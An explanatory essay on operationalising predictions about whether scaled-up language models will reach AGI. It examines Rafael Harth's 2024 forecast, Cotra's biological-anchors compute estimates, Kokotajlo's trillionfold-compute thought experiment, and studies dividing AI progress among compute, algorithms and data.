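# Making predictions about AGI testable: what "scaled-up" models are and what counts as a breakthrough

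## A 2024 prediction about scaled-up language models, and what it left undefined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether making today's AI models larger will produce AGI, or whether AGI requires a method that nobody has invented yet. Well-informed people have made confident predictions both ways, but nobody can score most of those predictions as they stand. Someone first has to operationalise each claim, by stating an observation that would show it true or false, and write resolution criteria, the rules by which a judge settles a bet or a forecasting question. Those rules have to define which changes to a model count as making it larger, which techniques count as already available, what software may surround the model, and what would count as AGI.

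Nearly all of those decisions came up in one short exchange on LessWrong, a forum where AI has long been discussed. In February 2024 Rafael Harth, a regular writer there, made what he called a "qualitative prediction" about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. It had three parts: GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and its rivals were not AGI; scaled-up versions of them would not be AGI either; and LLM technology "may not even be incorporated" into the systems that people eventually call AGI.

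In a later note, Harth wrote that he felt better about the prediction but still did not want to give his reasons for it. He thought that progress toward AGI was bad and that LLMs contributed little to it, so more investment in LLMs was probably good.

### The reader's questions

A reader replied that the prediction was hard to understand and examined it phrase by phrase, starting with architecture, the basic design of a neural network. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini are transformers, neural networks that compute, at each point in a text, how much each earlier word matters for what comes next. A transformer's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and developers set most of these by pretraining. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, explains pretraining with a nursery rhyme. Given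 only "Mary", the model estimates how likely various words are to come next. The training program compares this estimate with the actual next word, adjusts the parameters to make that word a little more likely, and repeats the process on text from all over the internet.

Recurrent networks and state space models can learn the same task, but they carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back over all of it. Harth said that his prediction definitely included such variants. The reader then asked about Sora, a video generator that OpenAI had announced that month and that could produce a minute of video. *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes Sora as a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures step by step, built on a transformer. It calls scaling such models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical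 world". Harth was happy to include Sora too, but he would not extend his prediction to "anything that trains based on language input and statistical prediction", because that would put almost no restriction on the architecture. Each inclusion made his claim bolder, since an AGI that grew out of a video model, for example, would now also count against it.

The reader then asked what "scaled up" meant. It could mean just bigger versions of the same thing with more training, or it could also include better algorithms and a better data curriculum, meaning the choice, quality, mixture and order of the training data. It might even include scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, a memory or repeated attempts at a task. Harth answered that he was most confident that pure scaling would not be enough, but that he was "also including the application of known techniques". He added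 that one could operationalise the prediction as the claim that AGI will require new breakthroughs, "although I realize this isn't a precise statement".

The reader's last question supposed that people will eventually settle on something to call AGI and will judge in hindsight that GPT-4 fell short. The reader asked whether that later judgement would be more accurate or whether standards would rise as machines improved. Harth agreed with the supposition but declined to go into the mechanism. The prediction therefore depends on a future consensus whose standard nobody has written down, and it can never be proved wrong if people raise that standard each time a model meets it.

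Harth acknowledged that the third part committed him to little. By "may" he meant a significant probability, not necessarily one above 50%. He would claim "full points" if a future AGI handled language without any neural networks. If it did use them, he said there would be "room to debate" how much they had in common with current models, and he named no outcome that would count against him.

### Four readings of "scaled up"

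The exchange leaves open at least four versions of the central claim, each allowing developers to do more than the one before. In the table, "passes" means a system meets whatever AGI threshold the two sides have agreed on.

| Reading | What developers may change | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scaling | Parameters, amount of data and training compute, with GPT-4's design and training recipe otherwise fixed | A larger GPT-4, with no added software, passes |
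| Better algorithms and data | Also the training method and data curriculum, within the same broad kind of model | A language model with an improved recipe passes on its own |
| Scaffolding | Also the software around the model | Model and software pass together, even if the model alone fails |
| Known techniques | Also any other method available in February 2024, in any combination | A system passes, and it contains no important method newer than February 2024 |

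Each class of systems contains the previous one, so each reading of the prediction implies the readings before it. If no system using known techniques will be AGI, for example, then no purely scaled one will be either. The last reading is therefore the easiest to refute. A purely scaled GPT-4 that passed would refute all four readings, while a scaffolded model that passed would refute only the last two. Harth's answer that he is "most confident" about pure scaling is not very informative, because a coherent forecaster must be at least as confident in the first reading as in the fourth. He gave no figure for either.

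In principle, pure scaling is the clearest of the four readings. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and a common rule of thumb for transformers is six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment of training text. Ten times the parameters and ten times the text therefore take about a hundred times the compute, or two orders of magnitude (OOMs). In practice, the reading is harder to apply. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that scaling works only with very careful engineering and the avoidance of many pitfalls. For example, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, often has to change as the network grows. A judge who took "nothing else changed" literally would exclude almost every large model. An outsider also couldn't check what had changed, since OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's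 size or training recipe when it released the model. The prediction is probably true on this reading, but it may never be tested, partly because a developer would need a reason to spend a fortune on an outdated recipe.

The second reading is closer to what companies do, but it is unclear what counts as the "same broad kind of model". After pretraining GPT-4, OpenAI used fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program strengthens whatever scored well. A later model trained with far more reinforcement learning therefore uses more of a method already used for GPT-4, but it may behave quite differently. According to *Teaching AI to reason*, training models to reason step by step did not seem to work before 2023, because single steps were so unreliable that the chains went wrong,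 leaving no nearly correct answers to reinforce. Then it began to work, and OpenAI built o1, one of the first reasoning models, by applying reinforcement learning to an existing base model. People still disagree about whether that was more scale or a new technique.

Harth gave an example of his own in February 2025, when he explained his thinking in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*. He no longer thought it dangerous to discuss, since the companies had evidently found the same problem. He had been giving models a puzzle about seven numbered cards in a circle. Four cards in a row must each have two neighbours that match each other, the other three must not, and the task is to name a sequence that works, such as 0-1-0-1-0-1-2. In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed at once and was wrong. After an update that June, a model still called GPT-4 wrote out a chain of reasoning and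 occasionally succeeded. DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's o3 went further, checking their conclusions and starting again when a check failed. The first improvement came within about two months and under the same model name, so size probably had little to do with it. It would count under the second reading of the prediction but not under pure scaling.

Harth never directly answered the question about scaffolding, but programmers were already wrapping models in tools and loops by February 2024, so his "known techniques" must include it. A year later, *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* gave scaffolding little weight. It argued that working out how to break a task into parts is usually the hardest part of the task, so the thing to watch was the performance of the bare reasoning model. That is a reason to expect scaffolding to fail, but not to exclude it from the test. If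 a model with software around it reached AGI first, Harth's prediction would have been wrong as he worded it in 2024. The third reading does need a limit, because with enough added software the language model becomes a minor part of a conventional program, which few people would call a scaled-up GPT-4.

The fourth reading is the closest to what Harth wrote. He said both that known techniques will not be enough and that AGI will require new breakthroughs, but these claims are not equivalent. If developers reached AGI with a few hundred small refinements invented in 2025 and 2026, the first claim would be true and the second false. The table allows small refinements whatever their date, which fits the second claim. A strict cutoff at February 2024 would fit the first, but it would exclude much of what the second reading allows, so the four readings would no longer nest. The cutoff also has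 to specify who must have known a technique, because a method could have been unpublished inside a company at that date, or described in an old paper but never tried at scale.

Optimists about scaling are no more exact. *Leon Lang's Shortform* lists things that people might mean when they say that scaling has hit a wall. One of the broadest is that a reasonable scale-up does not improve pretrained models, reasoning models, or agents that operate a computer. A reply points out that people who say "scaling works" should be just as specific.

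### Looking for a measurable threshold

*All of Rafael Harth's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's collection of his comments on other people's posts, includes some of Harth's attempts to tie his view to something observable. He kept a private set of ten problems that models had been doing badly on. When DeepSeek's model solved two, he was "pretty shocked", more by which problem it had solved than by the number, and his probability that LLMs can scale to AGI rose significantly, though it stayed below 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini-high then solved three. When someone asked what score would take him above 50%, he found the question tricky. The ten problems were a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the claim is about, and he let the results count against his view, which many forecasters do not do. But nobody else could run his private test, and he had not named a score at which he would concede.

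Another user had pointed to an existing prediction market, a site where people trade on the answer to a stated question. Harth turned it down because he would not be shocked if it resolved "yes". He had no "alternative operationalization on hand". A suitable one would have to involve AI doing serious intellectual work on real problems without any human input, since his view allowed AI to be very useful as an assistant. His *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* gives a rough threshold for AGI. A system must outperform what a smart person can work out in ten years, as opposed to ten minutes. Many definitions of AGI require much less, so a model could meet one of them without contradicting Harth's prediction.

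A worse problem is that part of the same post's argument is, as Harth himself said, "unfalsifiable." He suspected that LLMs are weakest on questions with no clearly relevant training data, such as which career to choose or which interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. People cannot agree on the right answers to most of these questions. He included the argument anyway because such questions may be an important class. If he is right, a panel of judges could not certify the missing ability, because the judges would disagree about which answers were good.

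LLMs could also have very large effects without meeting a forecaster's definition of AGI. Thane Ruthenis, commenting in September 2025 under Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), was "more sure of LLMs not scaling to AGI than ever". But he still gave roughly 20% to a group of scenarios in which LLMs scale to a transformative technology, to a runaway acceleration of progress, or to human extinction. If one of these happened, a judge who looked only at how much the world had changed might mark his AGI forecast wrong even though it was right by his own definition.

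### A claim that success can refute and failure cannot confirm

Harth's central claim covers every system of a certain kind at every future date, so one success would refute it. A failure supports it only weakly, because believers in scaling can always reply that a larger model might succeed. The claim can't be confirmed unless it sets a deadline or a limit on compute.

Even with a deadline, we can work out how much a failure counts as evidence only if someone said beforehand how likely success was by then. Suppose someone gives even odds that known techniques are sufficient for AGI, and a 40% chance that AGI arrives by the deadline if they are. Suppose also that no other route would deliver it that soon. If the deadline passes without AGI, the probability that known techniques are sufficient falls from 50% to 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5), or 37.5%. If the person had said 90% instead of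 40%, it would fall to about 9%. Harth's prediction came with no such figure, so nobody can calculate how much several years without AGI would support it.

A date alone does not solve this. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* has its deadline in the title, and a judge could settle it on that day once the two sides agree on a definition. But the forecast covers AGI built by any method. If someone invents a new kind of system in 2029 and it is AGI, the forecast is wrong, while Harth's claim that AGI needs a breakthrough still stands. If 2030 arrives without AGI, the forecast is right, but Harth's claim gains only the partial support calculated above. Harth's own timeline also gives little information about which methods will produce AGI. In 2025 his point estimate was more than ten years, perhaps fifteen, and he allowed that a paradigm shift could bring AGI sooner.

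A deadline a year or two away leaves so little time for scaling that failure shows almost nothing, while a distant one gives the field time to change its methods. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, written from the view that LLMs will level off, is confident that no transformative AI would arrive in 2023, fairly confident about 2024, and much less sure about later years. It argues that ten or twenty years is enough time to invent, refine and scale new techniques. By then, developers may have stopped scaling the old methods, leaving no failures of those methods to observe. Setting a limit on compute avoids some of this problem, because it ties the deadline to how much scaling has taken place.

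Betting money can force people to settle such details, but Harth thought a bet on this subject would be unfair. He argued that if he is wrong, there is a high chance he will be dead and won't have to pay, so he wouldn't be risking anything in the way a bettor should. He did offer another user, Nathan Helm-Burger, 600 of his "reputation points" against 200 that Helm-Burger's description of 2026 to 2028 would not come about. Those three-to-one odds make sense only for someone at least 75% sure. Harth added that people should probably stop taking him seriously if it became obvious that the world was racing toward superintelligence in the next few years. In a footnote, he specified that it would have to be obvious enough for him to agree, which made him the judge of his own wager. Helm-Burger accepted and suggested finding something more specific about the next twelve months.

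### "Was not used" and "was not sufficient"

Harth claimed that AGI will *require* a new method. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2031 using a method nobody had thought of in 2024. This wouldn't show that a new method was required, although many people would say that Harth was right. Engineers drop workable methods when a cheaper one comes along, so the old methods might also have led to AGI, two years later or at five times the cost.

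In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, Harth divides human thinking into a thought generator, which produces ideas, and a thought assessor, which deliberately checks them, and argues that LLMs have only the generator. Yet he grants that a generator alone can in principle carry out any chain of reasoning by writing down a step, reading it back and writing the next. He writes that whether LLMs can match an assessor in practice without having one is "the million trillion dollar question". His doubt is therefore about how reliably they could do so and with what resources. "Not sufficient" then has to mean not sufficient within some resource budget, which the 2024 prediction did not specify.

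If an AGI contained a large language model, that would count against the suggestion that AGI might leave out LLM technology altogether. The central claim would still be unresolved, because the decisive part might be something new attached to the model, in which case scaling language models would not have been enough.

A third case, in which a language model invents the breakthrough, fits neither description well. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) restates a view close to Harth's after another two years of progress: transformers will not become transformative AI themselves, but it now seems more likely that they will speed up the search for architectures that will, with timelines of two to ten years. If a scaled-up transformer designed its successor with little human help and the successor were AGI, Harth's claim would seem to hold, because the successor depends on a breakthrough. But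 a scaled-up language model would have produced that breakthrough, and the people who built the model would have needed no breakthrough of their own. Resolution criteria written in 2024 would have had to specify whether a method counts as sufficient when it reaches AGI by inventing something else.

The direct way to tell whether the methods of February 2024 were insufficient or just not used would be to build a system with those methods and as much compute as the successful system had, then see whether it also passes. A company that already has AGI would have little reason to pay for that experiment.

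## Holding techniques fixed and adding compute: the Cotra and Kokotajlo definitions

Some forecasters have tried to make claims about scaling precise with a thought experiment. They freeze AI methods at some date, add far more compute, and ask what the result could do. In November 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano named the kind of AI they have in mind "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI that people build without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought researchers could already write down a program that might reach superhuman performance given enough compute and tuning. He put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI above 10%.

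Christiano's definition was good enough for his purpose, which was to get safety researchers to start work on such systems immediately, but it is too loose for scoring a forecast. He expected the builders to fill in many details of how to design and train large models, so a judge would have to decide afterwards whether any of those details amounted to a new idea about intelligence. A judge would have the same problem with Harth's phrase "new breakthroughs". Christiano also set no limit on compute, and with unlimited compute almost anything might work.

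### The compute that 2020 methods would need

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take to train one transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It is defined by its effects on the world, so it is not the same as AGI, although later writers often treat the two as interchangeable. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, and her draft report grew out of discussions with Christiano and with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

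She started from the human brain, which she estimated to perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because human designs seemed somewhat less efficient than biological ones. For her main group of hypotheses, she then calculated the cost of training as

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience that would take a person one second. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴. K × P^α is the number of training examples, with α around 0.8. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. This is almost no time when the model is predicting the next word, but it might be months when the model is learning to run a project.

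Doubling the size of the model doubles F and multiplies the number of examples by about 1.7, so training takes about 3.5 times as much compute. H can make a far larger difference. Moving from a one-second horizon to a one-year horizon multiplies the compute by about 30 million, the number of seconds in a year. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She spread her probability over six hypotheses and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

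| Hypothesis | What it assumes | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The model learns nearly as efficiently as a child | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The data needed depend on the size of the human genome | Below 3 × 10³⁴ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
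| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains have ever performed | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | – | 10% |

Before combining the hypotheses, Cotra lowered the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already afford. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. She reasoned that if that much were enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have built one, so she set the probability of that amount to about zero and reduced it for amounts up to 10²⁷. The combined distribution has a median of roughly 10³⁵ FLOP.

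Cotra's report holds methods fixed less strictly than the phrase "2020 architectures and algorithms" suggests. It allows for training techniques that researchers "could design in a few years of effort", and it assumes that the necessary data and training environments are available. A training run of any design would also count in favour of a hypothesis if its total compute fell in the right range. A model trained in 2023 with a new training method could therefore qualify as a 2020-methods model.

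### From a compute requirement to a date

To get a date, Cotra compared the requirement with the compute a developer could afford each year, which is the FLOP per dollar multiplied by the dollars spent on the largest training run. Her spreadsheet starts in 2025 with 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and a run costing $1 billion. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of GDP. She modeled better algorithms separately, as a gradual fall in the requirement. Under the lifetime hypothesis, for example, the requirement halves every 3.5 years and can fall by a factor of about 100 at most. Across all the hypotheses, 2.5 years is a fair middle value for this halving time.

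By 2035, a dollar buys 16 times as much compute as in 2025, or 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and spending has grown 32-fold to $32 billion, which gives a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The compute requirement has halved six times since 2020, a factor of 64, so this run is worth about 1.3 × 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is close to the short-horizon median but almost four orders of magnitude below the overall median. The short-horizon hypothesis therefore contributes about half of its 20% weight, the lifetime hypothesis contributes most of its 5%, and the low ends of the others add a little, for a total somewhat above 15%. This fits the report's headline results, which Scott Alexander gave in *Biological Anchors* (2022) as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

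Cotra assumed that if none of the six hypotheses was enough, nobody would build transformative AI this century, an assumption she called somewhat conservative. Her model therefore leaves out the future Harth had in mind, where existing methods fail and a breakthrough then succeeds.

### A trillion times more compute

Cotra's median of 10³⁵ FLOP is about a trillion times the compute used to train AlphaStar or GPT-3. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo asks how likely transformative AI would have been by the end of 2020 if a "Compute Fairy" had visited Earth in 2016 and made all computers faster by the same factor, twelve orders of magnitude, with memory and bandwidth to match. Kokotajlo meant this to operationalise an existing debate about whether more compute alone would be enough.

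Kokotajlo imagined five projects to help readers answer his question. OmegaStar is an AlphaStar the size of a human brain that trains on the 30,000 games in the Steam library and then on predicting text, images and video. Amp(GPT-7) starts with a transformer of 10¹⁷ parameters. Its builders connect many calls to the model into a "bureaucracy" that splits up tasks, searches the web and leaves notes for itself. They then evolve 50,000 of these bureaucracies over 50,000 generations. Crystal Nights breeds intelligent creatures in a virtual world, and would have to be about a million times more efficient than natural evolution. Skunkworks designs machines inside very detailed engineering simulations. Neuromorph simulates a brain from an imperfect scan, fills in the missing details at random, and searches through many versions for one that learns.

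Kokotajlo's answer was 90%, though he wrote that it would have been 99% if he had gone only by his own view of the arguments. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%, a figure Kokotajlo got partly by measuring her chart with a ruler.

This difference greatly affects the forecast date. If someone raises the probability that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough from 50% to 80%, and scales up all the probability below that level proportionally, each cumulative probability there is multiplied by 1.6. The old 30th percentile becomes the 48th. Cotra's 30th percentile fell a little after 2040, so the new median is around 2040, about ten years earlier than hers. By comparison, Kokotajlo found that assuming compute prices fall at the full historical rate would move her median only to about 2045.

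The calculation depends on how the extra probability is spread. One commenter objected that projects designed to use 10³⁵ FLOP give no reason to think a much smaller amount would be enough. Someone could accept all five projects and still put nearly all their probability just below the limit, which would imply a much later date. Asking for a second probability, at a smaller increase in compute, helps a lot to show the spread. Joe Carlsmith, who had written a report on the brain's computing power, gave 65% for twelve extra orders of magnitude and 25% for six. From these, Kokotajlo guessed that Carlsmith would reach 50% at about ten, which translated to an even chance by 2033 in a later forecasting model.

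### Objections to the trillionfold question

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked why nobody had already made Neuromorph work for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Using Kokotajlo's own figure for computation per neuron, simulating 100 generations of 100 worm brains for a day each would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about $3 of computing. Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron individually. Shah pointed out that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the simulation would cost only $300. Kokotajlo admitted that he didn't know the worm research well enough to say whether anyone had succeeded. They discussed a bet, which Shah was willing to make if they could agree on an operationalisation and he didn't have to settle it.

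Kokotajlo thought Neuromorph was the project least likely to work, so this objection leaves most of his case unaffected. Shah's broader doubt, which applies to all five projects, is that people do not usually design things much better than evolution does, and that matching the brain with current technology might take more than twelve orders of magnitude more compute. Kokotajlo later talked to several people who gave less than 80%, and he then put about a 20% chance on scaling levelling off within the first six orders of magnitude.

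A commenter who worked in aerospace objected that engineers often lack good experimental data, such as data on how propellant moves in zero gravity, and that faster computers do not supply it. Kokotajlo agreed that this could undermine Skunkworks. He was less worried about Crystal Nights, because its virtual world has to be complex but not physically accurate.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, suggested using the compute to search for new learning algorithms instead of just training bigger networks. This makes it hard to say what "2020 ideas" means. Crystal Nights is already a search for whatever present designs are missing. If it succeeded, the resulting mind could depend on a principle that nobody knew in 2020. Kokotajlo would count that as a success for 2020 ideas, while Harth could reasonably call it a breakthrough. Kokotajlo accepted that enough compute would certainly work,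 because people can always search for the right architecture. He thought the real disagreement was whether 10³⁵ FLOP is enough.

The question also implicitly includes several years of engineering. The fairy makes computers a trillion times faster in 2016, so researchers have until the end of 2020 to learn how to use them, and they would surely discover things that nobody in the real 2020 knew. Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine the best version of each project, built by experts who had practised on smaller ones. Two people could therefore agree about scaling and still give different answers because they assume different amounts of new engineering.

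Nobody can run the experiment. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, calculated the theoretical minimum energy for 10³⁵ FLOP, assuming that each operation erases a million bits, and got 2.8 times the world's electricity generation in 2022.

### Which part of Cotra's forecast was wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) checks the trend assumptions in Cotra's model, drawing on John Crox's 2025 comparison with data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of it were close on spending and the price of compute. They greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming about 30% a year when the data showed about 200%. As a result, they predicted that effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

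After five years at those rates, the forecast is about 230 times too low. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the error. The rest comes from physical compute, partly because developers began training models for longer, which the forecasts had ignored.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a simple benchmark but not for a task that no model can yet do. Even without that adjustment, her estimate of progress would have been about 70% a year, still far too low. Alexander thinks this is because AlexNet's task was easy by then, and methods improve faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to discover. Cotra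 had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's version gives 2030 instead of 2043. Alexander treats this as good news for forecasting, since correcting two parameters would have made the forecast prescient. But nobody had built AGI when he wrote, so he was judging Cotra's date by newer forecasts. The data also measure only how fast developers are approaching the threshold, not the threshold itself, which was the part of the forecast that held methods fixed.

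Alexander's evidence about the threshold is that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, which he thinks rules out the "seconds" anchor. He seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. Cotra's H is how long it takes to get feedback during training, while Alexander's evidence is about the length of tasks the finished model can do. A model that learned mostly from next-word prediction and can do hours of work is close to what her short-horizon hypothesis describes.

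In a comment that Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph questioned whether the threshold had much to do with 2020. To judge how human designs compare with the brain, Cotra had looked at how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, among other cases. Schneider-Joseph argued that these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later. If he is right, Cotra's estimate for "2020 methods" was an estimate of the compute needed by human engineering in general.

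*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that Cotra's formula counts only training compute, so it missed the gains that reasoning models now get from computing for longer when they answer. It cites an estimate that GPT-5 was trained with about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, little more than twice as much as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter defended Cotra by arguing that computing for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace many orders of magnitude of training compute. Either way, a judge using Cotra's model would have to decide whether to count these gains as algorithmic progress or leave them out.

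The corrected rate suggests a way to score Kokotajlo's question without anyone magically supplying the compute. Suppose a developer trains a transformative model in 2028 with 10²⁸ FLOP. If methods have improved threefold every year since 2020, the run is worth about 6,600 times as much in 2020 terms, or 6.6 × 10³¹ FLOP. That is well under 10³⁵, so Kokotajlo would seem to have been right. But the conversion works only if 2020 methods could have produced the same model with that much more compute, and people disagree about whether they could.

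### A compute slowdown as a deadline

Other forecasters base their predictions on the compute that developers will actually have. They expect growth in compute to slow around 2030 because spending can't keep multiplying for long. One LessWrong commenter would treat it as a "huge update" towards needing a new paradigm if language models have not fully automated AI research by 2030 to 2032. By then, the commenter argued, further growth will require new chip factories, and the easily available training text will have run out. Another commenter proposed testing a language model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, together with the software around it. It would succeed even if it was clunky, as long as it could develop a better architecture within another year or two. Under this test, a language model that invents its successor would count in favour of language models, a case that Harth left open.

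These tests will probably take place, unlike the fairy's experiment. But they don't hold methods fixed, so a failure would be evidence against every method developers had tried by then, and a success would not show that the methods of 2020 or 2024 were enough.

According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, total compute capacity grew 2.6 times in the year to November 2026, while spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Four more years of fourfold growth would bring its spending to about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of the US economy. A slowdown by about 2030 therefore looks hard to avoid, although the 2026 figures do not show one yet.

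Individual training runs are also close to what Cotra expected. Her spreadsheet implies about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest run of 2026. A comment under *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10²⁷ for that year's largest models, based on the number of chips, three months of training and 40% utilisation. Reaching 10²⁹ FLOP, a hundred times more, would take nearly five years if training runs grow as fast as total capacity, or a little over three if they grow fourfold a year. Runs would then be large enough for the compute test between late 2029 and 2031, about when the slowdown is supposed to begin.

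If the slowdown comes sooner, current methods could miss a fixed deadline and still succeed later. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how long a software task AI can complete at a given reliability, measured by the time the task takes a person. From 2019 to 2025 this length doubled about every seven months. If its growth is proportional to growth in compute, then under OpenAI's compute projection AI will manage month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Someone who expects such a delay might give only a 30% chance that AI research is automated by 2032, even if current methods are sufficient. If they started with a 50% probability that the methods are sufficient, failure by 2032 would lower it only to about 41%.

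## Dividing progress among compute, algorithms and data

Any claim about pure scaling assumes that past gains can be split between more compute and better technique. Converting a 2028 training run into 2020 terms relied on the same assumption, because it treated better methods as a multiplier that applies equally to every model of a given year. Researchers have tested this assumption by retraining old and new designs side by side and by statistically analyzing hundreds of released models.

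The multiplier is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old training method reaches a certain performance with compute C, and a new method matches it with compute C/f(C), the gain is f(C). For example, if the old method takes 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one takes 2 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 5. The effective compute of the new method's run is its actual compute multiplied by the gain, which is 10²⁰ FLOP in terms of the old method.

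If f is constant, the new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at any size, and the gain divides clearly between compute and technique. But f may grow with C, in which case part of the gain appears only when a developer has both the method and a lot of compute, and there is no single correct way to divide that part between them.

The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models in 2024 and concluded that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their model treated this gain as a function of time alone. Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this implied every lab had equally good software at any given time, which was "clearly false". Parker Whitfill had pointed out that compute and efficiency are correlated across models, so a regression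 can misattribute the effect of one to the other. By Ho's account, the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower.

### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models, changing one component at a time, to find out where the factor of 22,000 came from. They varied the activation function (how each artificial neuron responds to its input), the way the network represents word order, the normalisation that keeps internal signals in a usable range, the learning-rate schedule, and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

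The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that was standard before transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues made all the changes together, they measured a gain of only 7.9 times. A study that tests improvements separately and multiplies the results will therefore overstate total progress, and how much credit each improvement gets depends on which ones are already in place. They did not test better data, better ways of cutting text into pieces, or mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word. Even with generous allowances for these, the total gain came to about 76 times, which is 290 times smaller than Ho's figure.

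They then looked at what happened as the models grew, using transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring this excess loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

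The gap grows because the two designs improve at different rates. In the fitted curves, excess loss falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is compute. Halving the excess loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. Most of the later refinements had little effect on the rate of improvement. A transformer whose main components were reverted to their early versions had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one.

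Gundlach and colleagues identified one other change whose value depends on scale, a new way of dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for this, often called the Kaplan rule after its first author. Under this rule, a developer with a hundred times as much compute would use about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each in this example. The two rules give similar results for fairly small models, but following the Kaplan rule wastes more and more compute as models grow.

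Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to Kaplan-style transformers is worth a factor of 352. Chinchilla's rule adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. Because these factors multiply, their shares have to be worked out on a logarithmic scale:

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) = 3.11 / 3.53 = 88%

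Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. The reconstruction still falls short of Ho's estimate by a factor of 6.5.

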